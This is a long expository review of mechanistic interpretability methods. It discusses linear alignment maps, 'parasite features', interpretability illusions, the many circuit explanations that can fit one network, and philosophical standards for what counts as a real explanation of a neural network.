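If unrestricted maps make every algorithm fit, an obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. With this restriction, a claim can at least fail. For example, researchers used rotations to look for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition and didn't find it. But linear maps can miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find variables the network doesn't use.

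### The case for linear maps

Each unit in a layer typically starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives. One weighted sum is enough to read a property that lies along a direction, so training may favour that format. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that transformers repeatedly rescale their activations. Rescaling changes a vector's length but not its direction, so information is safer in the direction than in the length. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store along directions in a form weighted sums can read grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

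Many experiments fit the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists linear directions for the Othello board, the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leanings. Strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write about the bridge. The theory is less complete. The proofs that training favours linear encoding apply only to a model's last layer, while experiments find linear encoding most clearly in the middle layers.

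### What linear maps miss

Some variables don't lie along directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found that small recurrent networks encode sequence positions in the size of a vector. These positions are layered like an onion, so any direction cuts through several layers. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, learned only this format, while larger ones gave each position its own set of directions.

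Frequency in the training text also seems to matter. Lee and colleagues report that the common relation between a country and its capital has a linear form in the models GPT-J and OLMo. The rarer relation between a company and its chief executive doesn't, even though earlier work found that models learn both well.

The best-known exception is less of a problem, because a linear map can assign more than one coordinate to a variable. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to count forward from a given day. A single direction can't put Sunday next to Monday without separating two other neighbours, but two coordinates are enough to represent the circle. The same applies to refusal and truthfulness, which seem to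 take up several dimensions, according to *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026).

The circle may not be continuous either. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, asked whether a point between Monday and Tuesday means something like "late on Monday". When they moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the circle at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The model seems to have seven separate states arranged in a circle, so an intervention that lands between them may test a state that represents nothing.

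These exceptions refute the claim that networks encode every feature linearly. Many researchers rely on the weaker claim that networks encode some features linearly. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute this, because a defender can always reply that the feature wasn't one of the "some". The weaker claim therefore can't justify using a linear map for any particular variable. They propose that researchers name the model, layer, feature and data for each claim, set an acceptable error, and specify whether they are claiming that the information is present or that the network uses it.

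### How a linear map can join two unrelated directions

Sutter and colleagues begin with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add one neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. Nothing else in the model uses this neuron, so adding it doesn't change the model's behavior. Yet a linear map can make the neuron appear to control the verb.

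Two numbers are enough to show how. Let g be the added neuron, with −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let n be the activation that controls the verb, which is "is" when n is below 0 and "are" when it is above 0. Singular subjects give n = −1. Now re-describe the two numbers as

u = g

v = n − 2g

This loses no information, because n = v + 2u. The experimenter copies u from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man and leaves v unchanged.

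| | g | n | u | v | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | is |
| Man, with u from the woman | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | are |
| Man, with only g changed | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | is |

The man's v is 1. When u becomes 1, n has to rise to 3 to keep v at 1, and this makes the verb plural. Holding v fixed has changed n as well, though the experimenter seems to have changed only the gender. In the last row, the experimenter changes g and leaves n alone, and the verb stays singular.

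Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. The map combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The problem is easy to notice here because the model still writes "the woman is", which refutes the rule that women take plural verbs. A parasite feature is harder to notice when the network's ordinary answers agree with the proposed algorithm.

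Their theorem says that a linear map can create a parasite under three conditions:

- One direction separates the two kinds of input, with a gap between them.
- Another direction steers the output, so that moving far enough one way gives one answer and moving far enough the other way gives the other.
- Inputs of the same kind lie close enough together along the separating direction.

Suppose g varies from −1.2 to −0.8 for men and from 0.8 to 1.2 for women. Copying u from one man to another then changes n by at most 0.8, which isn't enough to change the verb, while copying it from a woman to a man changes n by at least 3.2, which is enough. If the groups were too spread out, no factor in the formula for v could keep the verb the same within a group and also change it between groups. The theorem doesn't require the two directions to be related. For an exact match, the network must also give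 the algorithm's answers on ordinary inputs, because copying between inputs of the same kind leaves the answer unchanged.

Rotations can produce parasites too, but they need a wider gap between the values of g because they can't amplify a difference. Suppose the experimenter rotates the original example by 45 degrees and copies the coordinate (g + n)/√2 from the woman to the man. This adds 1 to both g and n, so n only reaches 0, the boundary between the singular and plural verbs. If g took the values −2 and 2 instead, n would reach 1 and the verb would be plural.

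### Parasites in real language models

Real models don't have an added neuron, so Sutter and colleagues looked for suitable pairs of directions that training had already produced. Their maps apply a rotation, then apply another linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates, so they are only slightly more flexible than rotations.

In Pythia-1B, researchers tried to make the gender of a singular subject control the number of the verb. Copying the learned coordinate from a sentence about a woman to one about a man made plural verbs more likely, including on sentences held out of training. The effect was more consistent across layers than with rotations alone. The same approach worked in Qwen2-1.5B, and in GPT-2 Medium rotations alone did about as well. In English, a verb's number doesn't depend on the subject's gender, so the models are very unlikely to use this rule.

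The addition experiment is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed its variable, the carried 1. If a model uses this variable, copying "no carry" into a sum that has a carry should lower the answer by 10. The slightly more flexible map produced this drop in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations had failed. One might conclude that the model stores the carry in a form that rotations can't isolate.

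To test this, Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random two-dimensional subspaces. With random digits, 45% of sums involve a carry, so the model should have made many mistakes if it had lost its only record of the carry. Sutter and colleagues treat the result as strong evidence rather than proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

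They also trained maps for rules that make no sense, in which the carry changed the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. The method can find a rule in which carrying a 1 adds 3 to a sum, so finding the sensible rule is weak evidence that the model uses it. The model may still compute a carry elsewhere, or encode it nonlinearly.

### What a genuine feature looks like

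A two-dimensional subspace can be drawn as a plane. Sutter and colleagues moved the activations of randomly chosen prompts to points all over this plane and recorded how the output changed. For both parasites, the activations of ordinary prompts formed two groups along one diagonal, in a region where the output didn't change. The output changed along the other diagonal. In the two-number example, g and n are perpendicular in the same way.

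For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B. Singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces verbs of the same number, so the same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

Checking whether the inputs lie in the matching regions seems to give better evidence than measuring the angle, because a linear map can change angles and the theorem allows parasites whose two directions aren't perpendicular. Sutter and colleagues also don't define "causally unrelated" directions exactly. They suggest that two directions are unrelated if they concern unrelated properties of the data, or if they don't interact inside the network. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry is related to an increase of ten, so the case against the carry feature depends on the experiments.

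### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already debated a narrower version of this problem. In their 2023 paper *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned of "interpretability illusions", which combine a direction that has no effect on later layers with one that is normally inactive. Sutter and colleagues count these illusions as a special case of parasites, which can also be built from directions that the network uses for other purposes.

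Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right completion is "Mary". They searched for a direction that records which name came first, both in the MLP of one layer (a block that processes each token separately) and in the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output). The table shows how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output scores disappeared when they copied different parts of the activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

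| What they copied | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights respond to | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when the part that the MLP's output weights ignore was removed. Copying the whole MLP activation even strengthened the right answer slightly. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later part of the model, so Makelov and colleagues had to approximate "later weights" by the weights of three attention heads known to matter for the task.

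Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that genuine variables can also lie partly along directions that later weights ignore. They used a tiny network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, since copying it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of that direction that the output weights ignore, the output rose only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change. By this check, even a direction that carries the signal looks like an illusion.

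This counterexample depends on leaving the direction short after part of it is removed, as Wu and colleagues did. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, returns the output to 5. This removes the loss here, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger. However, the illusory direction, which combines the first two hidden values, also gives 5 after rescaling. So the check gives the same result for both directions in this network, which supports the broader objection.

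Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating its hidden layer makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate. So whether a direction is an illusion depends partly on which components one treats as real parts of the network.

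Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, since copying the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components may each contribute part of a signal, so a partial effect can still matter. In their own search, Wu and colleagues found the order of the names in the residual stream with 70% accuracy, but in the MLP with only 4%. The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names, but disagree about whether the effect in the MLP should be called an illusion.

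### Which further checks help

One check is whether an intervention leaves the network in a state it normally reaches. Grant and colleagues show that interventions can easily fail this check. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Copying the horizontal coordinate of a point on the right edge into a point at the top gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.4r from the centre. In a network they built by hand, one such edit produced the intended answer in some contexts and an unintended one in others. In their tests on artificial data, methods whose edits were further from normal activations tended to work less well on new classes.

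But a parasite can pass this check. In the two-number example, if v is n − g instead of n − 2g, copying u from the woman to the man gives g = 1 and n = 1, which is the state for "the women". This state is natural, even though gender has no influence on the verb.

Testing on new inputs may not expose a parasite either. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) to control whether Llama-3.1-8B called it positive or negative. The intervention still made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other on test sentences with nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training sentences.

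Removing the subspace tests whether the network needs it, but the result can mislead in two ways. A network with a backup may still perform well without a variable it normally uses. Removing both g and n would ruin the model's verb agreement, but only because the model uses n. Changing g alone would show that the model doesn't use it, but in a real network the researcher first has to find the two directions that the map has combined.

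Testing a method on nonsense rules, like the carry that adds 3, measures how easily it finds variables that aren't there. Random tags serve the same purpose in tests of probes. If the method finds these variables, its other successes are weaker evidence, although the proposed variable could still be real. If it doesn't, the researcher may not have tried the kind of nonsense rule that would fit.

The most direct check is to trace how the network writes and reads the variable when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues did this for the direction in GPT-2's residual stream. They identified the earlier attention heads that write to this direction, and compared it with the direction that most affects which name the later heads attend to. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions and 1 for identical ones. This links the variable's causes to its effects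 in normal use, a link that a parasite lacks. But they knew which heads to examine only because earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 does this task.

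## How many explanations can fit one network equally well?

A parasite feature comes from a map that mixes directions. Even if researchers forbid mixing and match each variable only to whole neurons, many explanations may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran each remaining network, which they call a circuit, on its own. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly.

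Next, they tried to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A reading sets a cut-off for each neuron, with activations on one side counting as 1 and those on the other as 0. The resulting gates must fit the network's activity on XOR data. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

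### Two formulas in one network

The two formulas are

XOR = (A OR B) AND (A NAND B)

XOR = (NOT A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B)

NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The OR/NAND formula checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other formula checks whether only B is 1 or only A is 1.

A hand-made network of on-off units shows how both explanations can pass. Its first layer computes A OR B and A NAND B, and copies A. In its second layer, the "only B" unit switches on when OR and NAND are on and the copy of A is off. The "only A" unit switches on when all three are on. The output is on if either second-layer unit is on.

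| | OR | NAND | Copy of A | Only B | Only A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source: 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with OR from the source | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base: 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source: 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with "only B" from the source | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, the base and source give the same answer, and the intervention produces the opposite one, as the formula predicts. Both formulas also pass for every other pair of inputs. The copy of A only decides which second-layer unit switches on, so the output always equals OR AND NAND. It also always equals "only B" OR "only A".

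Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they apply the same standards to the same behaviour but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different neurons. These formulas are incompatible by that definition, but both are true of the hand-made network, which computes OR and NAND in one layer and "only B" and "only A" in the next. They conflict only if someone also claims that the network has no other intermediate steps.

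### Variants, levels and rivals

Two explanations of a network are rivals only if some possible result would favour one over the other. Counting the explanations that fit therefore doesn't show how many real disagreements there are.

Some of the explanations are notational variants. In another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas and found placements for four. Two of the four were

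NOT (A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

The two formulas are placed on the same neurons, and the placements differ only in which activations count as 1. Setting "A OR B" to 1 is the same physical intervention as setting "NOT (A OR B)" to 0, so no experiment on the network could favour one formula over the other. As in Anderson's mimicry argument, the formulas make the same predictions because there is a one-to-one translation between them.

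Some descriptions of a network are compatible because they belong to different levels. "The network computes XOR" describes the task, and "the network combines OR with NAND" describes an algorithm for it. Evidence for one isn't evidence against the other, but experiments can show which description stays true under more conditions. If retraining moves the OR step to a different neuron, the description of the algorithm is still true, but a claim about which neuron computes OR no longer is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed.

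The results also include true rivals. One circuit in the second XOR network had 24 readings. In two of them, one first-layer neuron computes x = A NAND B and another computes y = A NOR B, where NOR is 1 only when both inputs are 0. These two readings differ on a single second-layer neuron, which computes NOT x in one and x NOR y in the other.

| Input | x | y | NOT x | x NOR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
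| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No input gives this state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More XOR data cannot distinguish these readings, because they disagree only about a state that no input produces. But an experimenter can produce that state by running the network on 1, 1 and replacing the activation of the neuron for y with its activation from a run on 0, 0. If the second-layer neuron's activation then counts as 1, that neuron computes NOT x. The readings are therefore notational variants only if interventions are excluded as evidence.

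Twelve of the 24 readings use different cut-offs for the first-layer neurons. One neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. It computes NAND with a cut-off of −0.003 and NOR with a cut-off of 0.321. Both readings fit the neuron's activity, but each treats two of its three activity levels as the same.

Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian formulation uses position x and velocity v, and the Hamiltonian uses position and momentum p:

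L = ½mv² − ½kx²

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

Both descriptions of the spring imply that the mass accelerates at −kx/m. Méloux and colleagues take this to suggest that evidence may never single out one explanation of a network either. But the equation p = mv translates one description of the spring into the other. The spring is therefore a better analogy for the two formulas that swap 0 and 1 than for the readings that disagree about a gate.

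### Wider layers and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained to compute logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from 2 neurons to 5, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true number of readings is higher, because the search considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

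Fewer explanations fit when one network had to compute several gates at once. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity for each. The number kept falling up to four gates, and adding a fifth and sixth made no statistically significant difference. Training the networks to a lower error reduced the number of fitting algorithms only modestly.

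Language models do far more than six tasks, so the toy networks may exaggerate the problem. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which leaves little data to rule out explanations. But language models are much wider than five neurons, and widening the toy networks increased the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They had made those layers only three neurons wide to make them searchable, so the result doesn't show how many circuits would be valid in a network that is wide throughout.

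### Do language models have the same problem?

Researchers can exhaustively search only small parts of a language model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, including a Lion King riddle with the answer "Scar" and the intermediate step "Simba". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. In 28 cases across three small models, the replacement made the model rank the intermediate step above the correct answer.

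Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 lower-confidence cases and 4 of the 13 higher-confidence ones, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Two separate sets of neurons can each be enough to change the answer, so showing that one set is enough doesn't imply that it is the only set responsible.

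Circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rarer words for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

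Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. In six of these models, removing components had already shown that the two rules relied on different parts, and the tests told the rules apart.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, repeatedly analysed how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, varying choices on which competent analysts could differ, such as how to disable a connection and how to score the effect. Of the resulting analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it depends mainly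 on late layers. The circuits' functions agreed hardly more than chance would predict, so the circuits don't seem to be different ways of implementing the same computation.

The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. Different ways of disabling a connection may test different things about it. But Mahale studied only one model and one task, and circuits of a given size agreed more often than random ones.

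### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few of them. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature and infer its meaning from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

The same activations can be built from different lists of directions. The vector (3, 4) is 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but it is also 5 × (0.6, 0.8). If the goal is to use few directions, the second version is better for this vector, but the first may be better for others, so training produces a compromise.

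Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the features of sparse autoencoders are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features that still occupy the same subspaces. In two dimensions, they would find the same plane but different axes within it. A claim that the model encodes something in that plane would then be safer than a claim that one particular direction is the model's own unit. Choosing between the sets of axes would take further evidence, such as how later layers use the plane.

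### Testing equivalence without writing the algorithms down

Explanations are easier to compare when they are written out as formulas, but this is rarely possible for a language model. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require formulas. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

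To approximate this, one can take two models and make altered versions of each by changing components that don't affect the behaviour in question. Each altered version should still run the same algorithm as the original. One can then measure how well a linear transformation turns one version's activations into another's. If the two models run different algorithms, a version of one model should be more similar to another version of that model than to a version of the other model. If they run the same algorithm, this should happen only about half the time.

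Each round makes this comparison once from each model's side. If siblings are closer in s of the 2n comparisons over n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

With 100 rounds and 200 comparisons, the score is 1 if siblings are closer in 100 comparisons and 0 if they are closer in all 200. If they are closer in 187, the score is 0.13.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on hand-programmed transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers, and two counted to find duplicates. With 100 versions of each algorithm, scores were high between models that shared an algorithm. Average scores were 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

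Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores within the families were 0.73 and 0.92, against 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models unexpectedly resembled a GPT-2 model more than the other Pythia models did, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

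The test still requires knowing which components matter. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva identified them from published circuits, and Mahale's results suggest that another analyst might have supplied different circuits. The definition also needs to limit which mappings are allowed, because otherwise all algorithms for a task would count as equivalent under the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. And because the test compares two models, it can't be used to decide between two interpretations of one circuit.

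### Is one correct explanation needed?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They cite the dispute over interpretability illusions, in which Wu and colleagues could reply that their method still served both purposes. That is a fair defence of the method's usefulness, but it doesn't show whether the model normally uses the direction the method found.

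A unique explanation matters more to people who want to understand or certify a network. Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. A regulator who receives one report pointing to early layers and another pointing to late layers learns little about the model, even if both analysts followed published methods.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of an entirely different one just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest stricter criteria, requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and give causal grounds for leaving out any component.

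Requiring a single explanation is too strict, because people would have to choose between formulas that differ only in what they call 0 and 1. Usefulness alone is too weak a standard, though. The NOT x and x NOR y readings are equally useful to someone who only runs the network on its four inputs, but anyone who plans to edit the neuron for y needs to know which is right, and can find out with one intervention.

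## What makes a higher-level description a real explanation?

The weights of a language model and the order of its operations make up a complete machine-level account of it. With these and enough time, anyone could calculate the model's output for any text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a researcher with this account to a physicist who knows every particle in the universe and can move each one at will. The researcher may still not know which variables matter or why the model handles new inputs as it does. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the complete account is several billion multiplications that end in a high score for "Austin", and nobody could tell from reading it whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas.

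### The square peg and the round hole

In the 1970s Putnam used a wooden peg to argue that a complete account can fail to explain. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) gives the dimensions. A board has a square hole one inch on each side and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The short geometrical explanation is that the peg is rigid and narrower than the square hole, but its diagonal is (15/16) × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the round hole.

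One could instead list every particle in the peg and the board and calculate the outcome from the laws of physics. Putnam was willing to call this either a terrible explanation or no explanation at all, because it buries the relevant facts. The geometrical explanation also covers other pegs. A steel peg of the same size would behave the same way, and a peg half an inch wide would go through both holes. The particle calculation covers only one wooden peg, and someone would have to repeat it for each of the others.

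Lugg replies in *Putnam on reductionism* that one could accept the particle-level calculation as an explanation and just call it less revealing. Sober likewise distinguishes explaining too much from not explaining at all. The peg's colour explains nothing here because it has no effect on whether the peg fits, but the particles do. Scientists who discover which ingredients of cigarette smoke cause cancer have explained something, even if different brands contain different ones. Putnam preferred the geometrical explanation because it is more general, but Sober answers that scientists also look for laws about the details.

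Sober seems right that the particle account explains the event. The geometrical account adds knowledge of which differences matter. A good algorithmic description of a network would likewise show which differences in its weights and activations matter. But an empty description can also be short and general, so we need some other standard to tell good descriptions from empty ones.

### Saying what would change

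According to the philosopher James Woodward, to explain something is to know what would have made it turn out differently. Making the peg narrower changes whether it fits, but painting it doesn't. This standard excludes Putnam's description of the rock, which fits one run but doesn't specify what the rock would have done in stronger sunlight. It also excludes the claim that the display-only adding machine computes its answer from the sum in M, because changing that sum doesn't change the printed answer.

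The unrestricted alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues meet the standard, since they give the right answer after every interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues write that, from this point of view, such an implementation "looks impeccable". Parasite features can also meet the standard if the only evidence is that copying the feature changes the output as predicted. The complete list of weights meets it too, because it determines what would follow from any change to the network.

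Woodward's standard therefore gives no reason to prefer the higher-level account to the lower-level one. Sober points out that it is impossible to change the peg's width while leaving every particle where it is, so it is hard to see how an experiment of that kind could show that the width has effects and the particles don't.

### Naming real parts

Philosophers known as mechanists require more of an explanation. In the definition that Williams and colleagues use, a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. To explain how a network does the pair task, a mechanist would have to identify which part compares the first pair, which part compares the second, and how the network combines the results. The unrestricted maps don't meet this requirement, because each of their coordinates can depend on every neuron in a layer and the maps themselves do much of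 the computation.

An explanation must identify a real part and specify what it does. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) criticise many studies for locating a component that affects the behaviour without specifying what the component does. They cite work on a GPT model in which finding the layers that carry a fact didn't guarantee that editing them would change the fact effectively. Similarly, the transistors whose failure stopped only *Donkey Kong* were real parts that affected behaviour, but they did not specialise in that game.

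Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, on a stated set of inputs. This excludes an algorithm that only gives the right answers. However, an algorithm's steps may be values such as "same" and "different", while the activations are long lists of decimals. Comparing them requires a mapping, and the definition doesn't limit which mappings are allowed. Counting only whole neurons as real parts would exclude the relations in the trained pair network, which appeared only after a rotation, but counting any direction can let in a parasite feature.

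### Compressing and predicting

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, approaches the problem through the length of descriptions. In one example, a program prints ten rows of 90 dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, so that the picture consists of five black squares with gaps between them. The program then reverses some of the dots at random. To send the picture to someone else, one can transmit all 900 dots at one bit each, or transmit the rule and a list of corrections. If a share p of the dots is wrong, the most efficient code for the corrections takes about

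900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits, plus a few more to state the rule.

| Dots reversed | Bits for the corrections |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. At 50% noise, the picture is random, so the rule doesn't shorten its description.

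Real patterns also support prediction. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid switches on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours. A "glider" is a group of five switched-on cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps, unless it hits something. This takes far less computation than updating the grid 400 times.

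The complete list of weights does badly by this standard because it is equivalent to sending every dot. Unrestricted maps also do badly if their own length counts. Three gates give all 16 answers in the pair task, whereas the map that matched the network to an arbitrary algorithm needed a separate table of 240 answers. By the main criterion in Millhouse (2021), a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. A program that translated the states of Putnam's rock would need a longer list of states for every extra minute.

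A short translation can still do the computing that the system is supposed to do. Reading a running total into any stored list of prices takes only a few additions, and a program that reads prime-testing into a tape recorder need be no longer than an ordinary prime-testing program. The parasite that linked gender to verb number used only the formula v = n − 2g. Compression also doesn't guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

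### Predicting new cases

For Geiger and colleagues, a good explanation should help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further learning. Suppose a child succeeds at the pair task with shapes and faces. If she uses the three-gate algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also manage shapes and arrows, since she only has to feed the arrows into the comparison she already makes for faces. If she fails, her internal state at best represents sameness within a limited domain.

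This standard counts against the map between an algorithm and an untrained Pythia model, because the match failed when the names changed. It is weaker against false matches that happen to generalise, such as the wrong algorithm for three pairs of objects and the parasite that linked a sentence's topic to its sentiment.

Accurate prediction alone also can't be enough, since anyone can predict a network's answer to a new input by running the network. Geiger and colleagues therefore want the description to be compact too. They expect a compact description to generalise only if its variables are "native" to how the system works. That is plausible, but the investigator was trying to find out whether the variables are native.

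### Can internal variables predict mistakes?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, judging whether a price lies between two limits, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to locate its variables in the model on ordinary prompts. They then altered the prompts in two ways per task that shouldn't matter but made the model less accurate, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars, and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

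Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the algorithm's variable for the new prompt. Suppose a new sentence mentions Anna and then Ben, and the right answer is the first name. The researcher copies the part of the model's state that should encode "first" into a sentence about Mary and John that the model already completes correctly. The model should now choose Mary. The researcher repeats this with k different sentences:

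score = (sentences that give the predicted answer) / k

A low score suggests that the model hasn't computed the variable properly and will get the new sentence wrong. Using many sentences averages out the influence of their other features.

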